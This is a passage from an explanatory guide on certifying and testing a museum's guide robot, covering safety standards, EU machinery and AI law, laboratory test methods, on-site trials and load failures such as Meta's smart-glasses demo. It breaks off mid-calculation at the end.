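A museum can take some of its criteria from safety standards. Committees of experts write these standards, which are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. For most of them, the first thing to check is whether they apply to places open to the public.

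The main international standard for robots around the public is ISO 13482. The current edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has prepared a replacement for service robots in personal and commercial use, with requirements for physical contact between robots and people. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but had not published the new edition by June 2026. A buyer should ask which edition a supplier's certificate refers to.

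ISO 10218-1, the standard for industrial robots, is more recent, but it excludes uses where the public has access (ISO, 2025). The formula for keeping people away from a moving arm comes from the companion standard, ISO 10218-2. A museum can use that formula, but it can't treat an industrial certificate as evidence that a robot is safe in its entrance hall.

There is a gap in safety standards for humanoids and robot dogs. ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1 for robots that have to keep balancing to stay upright and may become unstable without power. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, several stages from publication. It leaves out robots that an operator steers entirely by remote control, and it will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. For other settings, it refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482. A dancing humanoid in a restaurant would therefore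 be outside its scope even after publication, although a fall is more dangerous among diners than among trained workers.

The North American standard UL 3300 fits a guide robot better. Its full title names service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, and its scope includes commercial robots that operate without a trained person stepping in (UL, 2025). *How Standards are Making Robots Safe for Public and Commercial Spaces* (UL Standards & Engagement) says such a robot must not endanger people or its surroundings in normal use or foreseeable misuse. The requirements deal with mobility and different classes of user, among other things. *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2025) presents the standard as a way to protect disabled people near robots in restaurants, shops and banks.

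UL 3300 may soon change. *TC 3300 Proposal Review Virtual Meeting* (2025), from the US consumer product regulator CPSC, announced a discussion of proposed amendments in September 2025. The CPSC lists this as a meeting on voluntary standards, so any requirement to comply in the United States comes mostly from contracts and insurers.

### What European law requires

#### The Machinery Regulation

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 EU directive from 20 January 2027. It covers the guide robot because motors drive its wheels and arms, but it doesn't cover a kiosk with no powered moving parts. The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, which can be the museum. An organisation that builds a robot for its own use counts as a manufacturer. An organisation can also count as one if it modifies a robot in a way the maker did not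 foresee, even by changing only the software, and this creates a hazard that calls for new protective devices.

The manufacturer has to carry out a risk assessment in much the same order as the steps described here, starting with the limits of the machine and its foreseeable misuse. Several of the detailed requirements bear directly on the failures of robots in public:

- **Emergency stop.** The control must be clearly visible and quickly accessible, and it must stop the danger "without creating additional risks". A combination of three gamepad buttons would be hard to defend under this rule, and so would a stop that drops a humanoid onto a diner. The manufacturer may leave out the emergency stop if it would not reduce the risk.
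- **Loss of connection.** An interruption of the network or the power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- **Limits on autonomy.** A machine whose behaviour evolves must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space". The written operating conditions are a natural place to define that space.
- **Contact and stress.** Protection against dangerous contact, and against psychological stress from the interaction, must suit people who share a space with the machine.

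One of the regulation's ergonomics requirements comes close to covering conversation. Where relevant, autonomous machines with evolving behaviour must respond to people "adequately and appropriately", including in words and gestures, and must explain what they are about to do. The requirement concerns the operator, defined as a person who installs, operates, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A visitor who asks the robot a question may or may not count as an operator. The requirement could be read generously as a ban on insulting replies, but the regulation has no test for whether a reply is appropriate.

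Most manufacturers can assess their own machines. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor, including safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". These could include software that detects people and stops the robot. But the regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the category covers a detector that was trained on photographs at the factory and has not changed since.

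At a trade fair or similar event, exhibitors may show a machine that does not comply if a visible sign states this and states that the machine will not be on sale until it complies. Even with the sign, they must take adequate measures to protect people during a demonstration.

#### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), most of these duties stopped applying directly to machinery, including robots, on 27 July 2026. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a robot's safety software has to meet the general rules for machinery but no detailed requirements for high-risk AI. EUROGIP points out that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes.

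Even those later requirements usually won't apply to the software that chooses replies. The European Union no longer treats AI as a safety component if it serves only user assistance, convenience or similar purposes unrelated to safety, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A model that recommends exhibits clearly isn't a safety component. One that directs visitors to the fire exits might be, and a museum could avoid the question by giving those directions from a fixed script.

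Other duties in the AI Act apply whether or not a system is high-risk:

- **Disclosure.** A provider has to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator, confirms that the 2026 amendments did not postpone this duty, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. A plastic robot with wheels probably makes the point by itself, but a lifelike face on a kiosk screen may not.
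- **Marking.** Providers of systems that generate speech or text must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. Those whose systems were already on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- **Staff knowledge.** Providers and operators must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The amended wording does not require them to guarantee any particular level, so a museum could comply and still have an attendant who can't stop the robot.

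A museum that tests the robot on ordinary visitors should expect the AI Act to apply, even if it calls the robot a prototype. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

A robot that watches visitors' faces for signs of frustration needs particular care, because software that infers emotions from faces can count as emotion recognition. The Act lists emotion recognition as high-risk, and people have a right to know about it. The high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027. A feature meant to help the robot notice its own mistakes could therefore bring more legal duties than the rest of its conversation software.

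### What the rules leave to the operator

Four of the eight rows in the museum's table concern injury or loss of control: the child in the robot's path, the arm beside the tablet, the emergency stop and the lost connection. Machinery law and the safety standards cover these four, although the museum still has to choose most of the numbers. The law and standards barely cover the other four rows. A guide robot could meet every requirement on movement and still send visitors to the wrong gallery, respond to the noise of a dropped tray, invent ticket prices and insult a child.

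Other laws can apply once such a reply has done harm. Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot wrongly promised, and an insult that singles out a visitor's religion or disability may breach discrimination law. But court rulings in such cases don't give engineers an error rate to aim for.

The museum therefore has to set its own criteria for hearing and replies, and can write them into the purchase contract. The contract should also require the supplier to announce every change to the speech recogniser or the language model, because the supplier can replace either remotely overnight, leaving the museum running a system it has never tested.

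## Testing in the laboratory

The museum can run most of the tests in its table before visitors encounter the guide robot. In a laboratory, the team can repeat a test exactly, change one condition at a time, and stop the robot when something goes wrong.

### From parts to the whole

Engineers usually test the parts first. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviews 247 papers on robot testing and describes four levels of test. For the guide robot, a unit test might check the few lines of code that limit its speed. An integration test checks that several pieces work together, such as the speech recogniser and the map. An end-to-end test runs the complete robot in a controlled setting, and an acceptance test puts it in realistic conditions to see whether it does what its users need.

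Parts that pass their own tests can fail together. If the recogniser outputs "gallery two" and the map lists only "Gallery 2", each may pass its own test, but the robot won't move. A robot builder interviewed for *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* (Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues, 2020) said that software and hardware that work properly in isolation frequently break when the software first runs on the physical machine.

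When the complete robot fails, tests of its parts help to find the cause. If the robot leads a tester to the wrong gallery, the team can repeat the request but type the correct words in place of the recogniser's output. If the robot then goes to the right gallery, the fault was in speech recognition, and if it goes wrong again, a later component is also at fault.

Each test needs a written starting state, input, expected behaviour and final state. Chur and colleagues give the example of a restaurant robot that starts in the kitchen with its map loaded and receives the coordinates of Table 3. It must avoid obstacles, never exceed 0.8 metres per second, stop within 0.3 metres of the table and report that it has finished. Testers can easily neglect the starting state, but a guide robot that passes with a full battery and no earlier conversation in its memory may fail after its fortieth visitor.

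### Replaying recorded requests

Recorded speech is better than live speech for comparing two versions of a speech recogniser, because people never say a sentence exactly the same way twice. The museum could record 30 people asking for ten exhibits each, then play the requests through a loudspeaker placed where a visitor would stand. Other loudspeakers would play noise recorded in the entrance hall, and the team would set the noise level with a meter at the robot's microphone.

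People raise their voices in a noisy room, so the speakers should hear the hall noise through headphones while they record. Otherwise the test will be harder than real use.

The table gives invented results by group. The 30 speakers are 18 adults with a local accent, six adults with other accents and six children. A request succeeds if the right destination appears on the tablet, even if the recogniser got other words wrong.

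| Noise at the microphone | Local accent | Other accents | Children | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 decibels | 99% | 97% | 90% | 97% |
| 70 decibels | 97% | 88% | 75% | 91% |
| 76 decibels | 86% | 68% | 45% | 74% |

At 70 decibels, the limit in the museum's operating conditions, the robot meets the overall target of 90% but falls short of the 80% target for at least one group. The bottom row shows what would happen if staff left speech switched on during a loud Saturday lunchtime.

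Software can also generate difficult recordings. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) counts how many generated recordings change a recogniser's transcript, but cautions that a changed transcript is not in itself a meaningful failure. People also rate the recordings, because errors on sound that no person could understand should not count against the recogniser.

Afzal and colleagues point out two weaknesses of replaying recorded data for robot sensors in general, and both apply to recorded speech. Developers who keep adjusting a system to the same recordings may end up with one that works well on little else, so the museum should reserve some speakers' recordings for the final test. A recording also can't respond when the robot asks "Did you mean the dinosaurs?", so the team needs live testers for anything longer than one exchange.

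### Varying people, light and crowds

To test the robot's sight, the museum might choose six kinds of person: a toddler, an older child, a standing adult, a crouching adult, a wheelchair user and someone with a walking frame. With four light levels, three crowd sizes and eight directions of approach, that makes 576 combinations. At two minutes each, testing them all would take about 19 hours.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests. In its pairwise form, the team chooses tests so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, such as a wheelchair user in dim light, a wheelchair user in a crowd, and dim light with a crowd. Here 48 tests are enough, which takes just over an hour and a half. However, pairwise testing can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine. There are 72 combinations of person, light and crowd, so 48 tests must leave out at least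 24. If the team suspects that the robot will miss a toddler in a dim, crowded hall, it should add that test by hand.

The edges of the operating conditions should also have their own tests. The museum's lower limit for light is 100 lux, so the team should try 105 and 95. At 105 the robot has to work normally, and at 95 it has to do whatever the museum planned for conditions outside the limit. Software engineers have used this method, called boundary value analysis, for decades, but Chur and colleagues found no paper that applied it to robots.

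Dummies are right for any test in which the robot might hit someone. Real people are better for tests of detection alone, with the robot's wheels and arms switched off. A wheelchair user leans, turns and reaches in ways that a seated dummy does not, and can tell the team if the tablet is too high.

### Asking the same question many times

A language model's replies to the same question can vary, so testing each question once is not enough. If the model gets a question wrong 5% of the time, asking once will miss the problem 95% of the time. Asking ten times will still miss it 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>), and asking 50 times will miss it 8% of the time. Many models have a setting that controls how random their word choice is. Testers sometimes turn it down to make results repeatable, but they should keep it at the level planned for public use, because changing it changes the system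 being tested.

The team should also vary the wording. The system may answer "How much is a child ticket?" but not "Do kids pay?" Staff at the information desk can supply real phrasings by recording visitors' questions for a week, including those nobody at the museum can answer.

Scoring starts from a list of approved facts. Checking each claim in a reply against the list helps catch false claims that accompany a correct answer. For example, a grader who looks only for the right ticket price would pass a reply that gives that price and then adds a family discount that does not exist.

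Asking 200 questions in five wordings each, ten times per wording, produces 10,000 replies. At 20 seconds a reply, one person would need about 56 hours to read them, and would have to start again after the next update. Most teams therefore use an automatic grader.

#### How automatic graders go wrong

The grader is often a second language model. It receives the question, the reply and the approved facts, and outputs a pass or a fail. It may fail a correct reply because the robot said "half past five" and the approved facts list the time as 17:30. It may also pass a wrong reply that sounds sensible. This second error is more likely when the grader is built on the same model as the robot. Similarly, the AI chief executive in Anthropic's shop shared the AI shopkeeper's blind spots.

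Even a fairly good grader can give a misleading total. In an invented example, 200 of the 10,000 replies are wrong. The grader catches 90% of those and also fails 3% of the correct ones. It therefore flags 180 wrong replies and 294 correct ones, 474 in all. The apparent error rate is 4.7%, more than double the true rate of 2%. If the team knows how often the grader makes each mistake, it can correct the figure:

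true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the error rate is (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02, or 2%. But this result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the team believed that rate was 4% instead of 3%, the formula would give 0.9%.

People have to measure those two rates, and they should grade the replies without seeing the automatic grader's verdicts. Reading all 474 flagged replies takes less than three hours. Finding the errors that the automatic grader missed is harder, because only 20 of the 9,526 replies that passed are wrong. A random sample of 500 of those would contain about one. The team can instead add replies that it knows to be wrong and count how many the automatic grader catches. Wrong replies saved from earlier versions of the robot are best, since invented errors may be easier to spot.

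Two people should also grade some of the same replies independently. If they often disagree, the criterion is too vague, and the team should reword it before blaming the grader. A corrected percentage is not enough for a serious failure, such as wrong safety advice, so someone should read every flagged reply.

#### Deliberate misuse

People who did not build the robot should write the hostile remarks for the museum's table. They need time with the complete machine as well as the text interface, and an attendant who can stop the robot. Each bad reply they provoke is then added to the permanent set of tests, which will show whether a later update brings it back.

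### Tests that need no right answer

Many of the robot's tasks have no single right answer. Nobody can specify its path across a gallery to the centimetre, and a good description of a painting can take many forms. The team can still test these tasks by changing something that should not matter and comparing the robot's responses before and after the change. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) uses it to test software that works out the position of a person's body from pictures, so nobody has to mark the correct positions first.

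#### Background music

In the first example, a tester plays "Where are the dinosaurs?" to the robot twice, the second time with quiet piano music from the museum café. The robot should choose the same destination both times.

Recent tests suggest that this is worth checking, above all in systems that feed sound straight into a language model. *When Silence Matters* (2025) gave such models written questions along with unrelated sound. Noise, everyday sounds and even silence disrupted the answers, and longer or louder sound had a greater effect. Changing the instructions did not help. Letting the model answer several times and combining the results did help, but took considerably more computing. *Selective Listening* (2026) compared the answers to each question with and without unneeded sound, and found changed answers in every model it tested.

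*Hearing is Believing?* (2026) played café chatter and music over spoken questions, at about half, equal to and double the volume of the speech, and found no stable effect on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a model's answers can change without becoming more agreeable. If the guide robot has a separate speech recogniser, its language model never receives the music, so the test mainly shows whether the recogniser can cope.

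#### An object beside the route

For the second example, the robot leads a tester from the entrance to the dinosaurs, then repeats the trip with a suitcase against the wall, well clear of the route. The two paths should be nearly the same.

In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of comparison on simulated robot arms. They tested five models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. They began with 1,864 runs in which the arm had completed its task, such as picking up an apple, and made five changed versions of each, 9,320 in all. Replacing the verb with a synonym, adding an object or changing the lighting should have made no difference. Telling the robot not to do the task or moving the target should have altered the arm's path.

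The team measured the distance between the old and new paths and tried three limits for an acceptable distance. It also ran an ordinary check of whether the arm had completed the task.

| Limit on the difference | Failures found only by the ordinary check | Only by comparing paths | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 metres | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 |
| 0.2 metres | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 |
| 0.3 metres | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 |

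The ordinary check found 4,295 failures in every row, since it does not depend on the limit. The comparison's total fell from 7,182 to 2,300 as the limit rose. These totals largely reflect how Valle and colleagues chose the three limits, which they set so that about 20%, 50% and 80% of the measured differences lay below them. They describe the violations as potential faults, so the 3,527 violations in the first row should not count as 3,527 defects.

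The kinds of failure the method found are stronger evidence for it. Two experts watched videos of a sample of 192 failures. The comparisons often revealed collisions, unstable movements and needlessly long paths in runs that the ordinary check had passed because the arm finished its task. A museum would care about all of these, because its robot should reach the dinosaurs without bumping into a pushchair.

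The extra object caused the most violations in most of the tests. But it stood only 10 centimetres from the target, so some of the detours may have been sensible.

Choosing the limit takes some knowledge of the job. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts changes into minor, small, moderate and large, counts only the last two as violations, and leaves the boundaries to people who know the application. The museum can start by running the same walk ten times with nothing changed. If the paths already differ by 15 centimetres, a limit of 10 centimetres would mostly detect random variation.

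#### How many alarms are real

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran 561,267 metamorphic tests on three language models, using 36 kinds of change to the input. In one test, GPT-4 correctly answered that a statement did not follow from a text, then reversed its answer after a rewording. Testers could detect the error without knowing the right answer, because the two answers could not both be right.

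On average, 18% of the tests reported a failure. The researchers checked 937 of these by hand and judged about 60% to be real failures. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the software behind the study, adds that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the change and the task. A false alarm can occur, for example, when replacing a word with a supposed synonym changes the meaning of a question. The models are now old, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current ones, but the false alarms come mostly from the method and will probably persist.

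In the same study, checks against known answers found more faults than the comparisons did, though the comparisons caught some that the checks missed. A comparison can't detect a consistent mistake. If the robot always sends people to the wrong floor for the café, its answers with and without piano music will match.

### Simulated crowds and visitors

A simulator is a computer model of the gallery, the robot, its sensors and the people around it. It can run thousands of walks overnight, including ones that would be dangerous to stage, such as a child running into the robot's path. Some simulators also search for situations in which the robot fails. In an example from Chur and colleagues, software repeatedly rearranges a restaurant, favouring layouts in which the robot gets blocked, collides or drives too fast. Because the computer places every hand and plate in the scene, it can also supply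 the right answer for each simulated picture, even when glare or another object hides part of the view.

Language models can also simulate visitors. The team gives a model a goal, an age and a level of patience, then has it talk to the robot's reply software. This is an inexpensive way to find errors that appear only after ten turns.

Simulated people are the weakest part of laboratory testing. A language model playing a tourist tends to write complete sentences, stay on the subject and wait for the answer. Real visitors talk to each other, point, walk off or say nothing, as most of the curious groups at the Osaka mall robot did. Typed conversation also leaves the microphone untested. Simulated pedestrians are similarly unrealistic if they follow a rule such as stepping aside when something approaches. A robot can pass every test because they move out of its way, then get stuck after launch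 when a child doesn't move.

Chur and colleagues report that modelling people's movements is often infeasible, and that friction, wear and imperfect sensors also make simulated results differ from real ones. Robot builders know about these limits. All 82 developers who completed the survey for *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (2020) had used a simulator, though a survey about simulators naturally attracts people who have. Few of the developers Afzal and colleagues interviewed used one for testing.

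There is some disagreement about how many bugs simulation misses. Afzal and colleagues cite a study suggesting that developers could have reproduced many real robot bugs in simulation, while one of their interviewees thought it unlikely that simulation would find the bugs that turn up in the field. Both may be right, because a bug is much easier to reproduce once somebody has described it. Simulation is therefore good for finding mistakes in route planning and for checking repairs. Good results with simulated visitors are a reason to start testing with real ones, but they are weak evidence of how real visitors will behave.

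### Tests with a hidden operator

A Wizard of Oz test lets a team study people's reactions before the software exists. In the summers of 2022 and 2023, researchers from Cornell Tech drove two rubbish bins on wheels around public plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn, for about 20 hours in total. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025) recounts that they had tried the idea in a campus café about ten years earlier, using a bin on the base of a robot vacuum cleaner.

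People in the plazas assumed that the bins drove themselves. *SSUP-HRI* (2024) describes how the operators kept the bins in sight for safety, but hid their controllers or wore sunglasses so people couldn't easily tell where they were looking. The researchers could watch how people called a bin over, put rubbish in it or ignored it without first building a machine that could recognise this behaviour.

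The operators' decisions were part of what the team was studying, but they also hide much about how a finished product would perform. An operator across the plaza can see someone behind the bin holding out a cup, which the bin's own camera might miss. An operator also understands at once that a person who pulls in their legs may want the bin to leave. When one bin got stuck on uneven ground, an operator drove the other one over to push it free, which would have made both machines look clever to onlookers. A finished product would have to detect that it was stuck, call the other bin and guide it to the right spot, and the test provides no evidence that software could do this.

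However, the bins got stuck on small stones and were hard to steer in a straight line, and no operator could hide these mechanical problems from the team.

The museum can make its own test more realistic by restricting the operator. The operator sits in another room, receives only the recogniser's text and the picture from the robot's camera, and can choose only actions the robot will be able to perform. The team adds the delay it has measured in the real software. If the operator can't tell from the camera picture whether a visitor wants help, the software probably can't either. The team can later use the visitors' questions to test the real reply software.

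### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means causing a fault deliberately to see how the system responds. The museum should do this with the complete robot, because even if one part reports its own fault correctly, the next part may not respond to the report.

The network is a good first thing to test. During early tests of the New York bins, one drove out of radio range just before the operator sent a command to stop, so its motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received. The team added a timer to the controller that switches off the motors after one second without a signal. A robot moving at 0.8 metres per second would still travel 80 centimetres before the timer acted, which is too far if a visitor is standing half a metre away. The guide robot would need a shorter limit or a sensor that can stop it without the network.

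A slow connection can be worse than a lost one, since the robot may carry out an instruction that was right five seconds ago but no longer is. The team should test the robot with delays of several lengths as well as with the cable unplugged.

Cameras can also fail partially. Covering the lens is an obvious test, and most software should detect a black picture, but a greasy fingerprint is harder to detect. A frozen picture may be the most dangerous fault, because the software keeps receiving a clear view of an empty gallery even when someone is in the way. To test this, the team sends the software the same image repeatedly while moving a dummy in front of the robot, and checks that another sensor stops the robot.

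The team can test how the robot handles a low battery by asking it to start a long guided walk. The robot should decline the walk or shorten it, and should never switch off in a doorway with a group behind it. A weak battery can also make a computer restart without anyone noticing. One of the engineers interviewed by Afzal and colleagues has the robot record every restart and uses software to search the logs for unexpected ones. The museum could easily do the same.

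After testing single faults, the team should test a few pairs of faults that a crowd could cause together, such as an overloaded wireless network and a blocked camera. A robot that handles each fault by relying on the other component will have no fallback when both faults occur.

### Testing again after every change

A small change to one part of a system can have effects elsewhere. If the museum instructs its language model to be briefer, the model may stop mentioning that the lift is closed. A new recogniser that outputs "2" where the old one wrote "two" could break the search for a gallery. Regression testing, which means repeating all the tests after a change of model, instructions or supplier, can catch such effects.

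An update can introduce new mistakes even when the total score improves, so comparing totals is not enough. If the old version answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 955, the new version may have corrected 30 old mistakes and made 25 new ones. Someone should read those 25, because one of them could be a wrong answer about fire exits.

Staff could also ask the system the same 50 questions every morning before opening, to catch changes that the supplier has not announced. A sudden difference in the answers would be a reason to switch off free conversation and repeat the full set.

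The tests that use recordings and written questions can run overnight without staff. The tests with dummies, the emergency stop and the deliberate faults might take a day or two. A museum that can't spare that time after every update should agree on fewer updates with its supplier.

Chur and colleagues note that automatic systems for building and testing each new version are uncommon in robotics. One engineer in the 2020 interviews had tests that ran every night, but said they produced some false alarms. Staff who see false alarms every morning learn to ignore them.

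### What keeps developers from testing

Afzal and colleagues interviewed 12 people and set aside two who did not work on robot software. The remaining ten interviews can't show how common each obstacle to testing is, but they include vivid examples. Testing on real machines is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous; one robot arm moved unexpectedly and hit a tester's knee. The engineers also found it hard to foresee unusual conditions. One learned only in the field that some of the robot's hardware sent strange sensor data at −30°C. Others could not define correct behaviour precisely enough for a computer to check it.

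Some obstacles to testing were cultural. One developer said, "The biggest bottleneck in testing robotics is developers not wanting to do it." Clients also pressed for quick delivery, and several people relied on intuition to find faults.

*Robotics Software Engineering* (2020) found that people who build service robots spend much of their time on real-world tests, yet regard robustness and validation as their biggest challenges. Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger (2022) wrote that surprisingly little was known about how service robots are tested.

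In their 2026 review, Chur and colleagues counted 43 papers on simulation and 41 on field tests, but only seven on integration tests and three on unit tests. They also found a lack of common standards, which makes results hard to compare. The counts cover only published papers, and companies may run thousands of unit tests without writing a paper about them. The selection of papers was also fairly subjective, since two reviewers judging a trial batch of 60 papers by title agreed on only half of them.

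Cost is probably the hardest obstacle to remove. One manager told Afzal and colleagues that paying an intern to test the robot by hand was cheaper than building a camera system to do it automatically. That may well be true for a start-up with one robot and a few releases a year. The argument is much less convincing for a museum robot whose language model can change overnight, because an intern can't ask it 10,000 questions before the museum opens.

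## Trials on site and the decision to open

A laboratory can reproduce the noise and light of the museum's entrance hall, but not a school group sheltering from the rain while hundreds of phones use the wireless network. The guide robot therefore needs further tests in the hall itself, starting with those that expose few people to it. The team first visits the hall at the hour when the robot will work, then runs the robot there while the museum is closed. Next, the team brings in invited users, and then it opens the robot to the public in stages, with staff beside it.

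### Getting permission

Getting permission for a trial on site can take longer than the trial itself. *Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts to place a multilingual robot in a student services centre at a UK university. The researchers sent numerous emails before a manager would meet them. A new manager, who had not heard of the project, then agreed to a date in January 2024. Shortly before that date, the management changed again and cancelled the trial. The researchers spent several more months regaining the staff's support, partly by showing them videos of the robot and every dialogue it could hold. The trial ran just before the 2024/25 academic year.

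Staff at a Scottish charity for refugees also refused the robot at first, although one of the researchers had volunteered there for two years. They had never seen it working and could not imagine it in the room where they advise people. After a demonstration they agreed to a trial, but suggested their lounge instead. The lounge was probably a better place, because people there can choose whether to approach a robot.

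Ashkenazi and colleagues recommend live demonstrations, and clear documentation in case the staff change. Their advice is based on only two sites, but it takes little effort to follow.

### Visiting at the right hour

The team can learn little about a Saturday from an empty hall on a Monday. *On Experimental Robot Deployments in Public Spaces* describes trials in two American plazas in the early afternoon, when the most people were passing through. The museum should take the noise reading for its operating conditions at an equally busy hour. On the same visit, someone can measure the light at each place where the robot will stop and the wireless signal along every route.

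*Studying Drink-Serving Service Robots in the Real World*, by Langedijk, Odabasi and colleagues, lists the network among the biggest technical challenges of preparing a trial. If the site can't provide a reliable connection, the team has to bring its own equipment.

A site visit also goes out of date. *Please Follow Me to the Next Stop* (Reyes-Cruz, Boudouraki and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that gave 15-minute tours of a university gallery in Nottingham, England. The gallery showed three different exhibitions in the year between first contact and the tours. One included works that hung from the walls without touching the floor, which raised the question of whether the robot could avoid them.

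### Trials without the public

The Nottingham team spent a full day in the gallery in February 2024 while it was closed. They first walked through it without the robot and marked the places that might cause trouble. The robot then made its map by following a person into every corner. The room had to be otherwise empty, because the robot would have recorded any passer-by as a permanent obstacle.

A gallery attendant said the closed day also helped her trust the robot, because she could watch the mapping and the tests and ask questions as they happened. The managers agreed to a public trial, and the robot gave tours from 16 to 21 July 2024. The six days of tours had taken about a year to arrange, although Reyes-Cruz and colleagues attribute some of the delay to the way universities work.

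In its own closed trial, the museum should run the robot along every route in both directions, disconnect the network in the gallery with the weakest signal, and check every place where the floor changes. Staff who will work beside the robot should start it, move it and shut it down using only the written instructions.

### Invited users

Invited users should include children with their parents, wheelchair users, people with different accents and people who dislike robots. The team should tell them no more than an ordinary visitor would know. An attendant stays within reach of the stop control, says as little as possible, and writes down each time a user needs help. If the attendant says "try speaking up" and the next attempt works, the first attempt still counts as a failure.

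Langedijk and colleagues distinguish a period when engineers supervise the robot from a later one when the site's staff run it alone. By the later period, the technology should work well enough for the trial to show whether the robot is useful. The museum needs both periods, because a robot that works only with its engineer in the room is not ready for the public.

Uninvited people will probably join in. In one of these drink-serving trials, at a German care home, the researchers had collected consent from the residents and staff of certain floors, but relatives and residents from other floors came to visit too. If the museum holds its invited trial during opening hours, it has to plan for visitors who walk in halfway through.

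### A checklist from experienced teams

Much of this advice used to pass from one researcher to the next by word of mouth. Liang and colleagues tried to write it down in their 2026 checklist. Each member of the team listed the steps they had taken in their own public trials, or wished they had taken. They merged the lists and sorted the steps by phase (before, during and after the trial) and by whether they concerned the robot, the people or the public site. The checklist has 48 topics, each on a card with detailed items on the back. Six outside researchers then reviewed the cards in hour-long interviews, and the team added most of what they suggested.

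Several items deal with the conditions that caused failures in earlier sections:

- **Noise:** check that people can hear the robot, and make its volume adjustable.
- **Light:** look for places too dark for the sensors, and choose displays that people can read in bright light.
- **Network and power:** try the wireless connection in several places, and find sockets for charging during the day.
- **Staff:** decide who will be physically present, what they should do when something goes wrong, and how they will answer common questions such as "What is the robot doing?"

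The checklist also covers things an engineer could easily forget, such as keeping emergency exits clear, staying in touch with cleaners and guards, and giving the robot's attendants breaks.

One member of the team used the checklist for the trial in a university rotunda described earlier. It prompted the researcher to write two short guides, one on starting the robot and one on what to do when things go wrong. With these, the attendants could fix simple problems without calling for help. But despite the checklist, the motor overheated in the unexpectedly large crowd, even though the researcher had used the same robot several times before.

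Liang and colleagues present the checklist as a collection of expertise. They do not compare trials that used it with trials that didn't, so there is no evidence yet that it reduces failures. All six interviewees thought it could be useful, but people who use it may still have just as many breakdowns. A museum should probably use it anyway, because reading the 48 cards takes an afternoon and forgetting one item can waste a day of the trial.

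### Load that rehearsals leave out

The overheated motor is an example of a failure that depends on load, meaning how much work a system has to do at once or over a day. If the guide robot's wheels turn for 20 minutes of every hour in tests but 45 minutes in a crowd, the motors produce more than twice as much heat in the crowd, even though no single movement is harder. Testers would not find this problem in a hundred short trials with a rest after each.

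Meta had a similar failure in September 2025, when it demonstrated new smart glasses on stage. A chef wearing a pair asked the AI assistant how to start making a sauce, and the assistant kept answering that he had already combined the base ingredients. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, blamed the Wi-Fi (Lutz, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi after the live demo of his new glasses*).

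Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, later gave a different explanation on Instagram. According to UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025), he said the loudspeakers had broadcast the chef's command and started the assistant on every pair of these glasses in the building. Meta had routed the building's assistant traffic to a development server to protect the demonstration, and requests from all those glasses overloaded it. A TechCrunch report quoted on Slashdot adds that this had not happened in rehearsal because fewer glasses were present.

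Engadget's *Meta CTO explains the cause of its embarrassing smart glasses demo failures* (2025) also reports the explanation, but all these accounts rely on the same Instagram session, so they confirm only what Bosworth said. Nobody outside Meta appears to have checked the server's records. The overload is plausible but doesn't fully explain the failure, because an overloaded server would normally answer late or not at all, and the assistant gave a wrong answer several times. UploadVR suggests that the server might have returned stored replies from a rehearsal, or that Meta might have partly faked the demonstration.

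If Bosworth is right, the special server was a precaution that helped to cause the failure. It made the demonstration different from normal use, and the rehearsal tested it with too few devices. The museum should rehearse with the same network settings it will use on opening day. Software can send the robot's server as many requests as a full hall of 2,000 visitors would. Staff can also keep stepping into the robot's path for a whole day while the team records the temperature of each motor.

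A second demonstration failed for another reason. Zuckerberg tried and failed four times to answer a video call on the glasses. Bosworth said that the display had gone to sleep just as the call arrived, which triggered a bug that Meta had never seen in "a hundred" tests. A hundred successful tests are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3%.

### What a run of successes can prove

Suppose the guide robot answers 300 requests without a failure. If every request has the same chance *p* of failing, and one failure makes no other more likely, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

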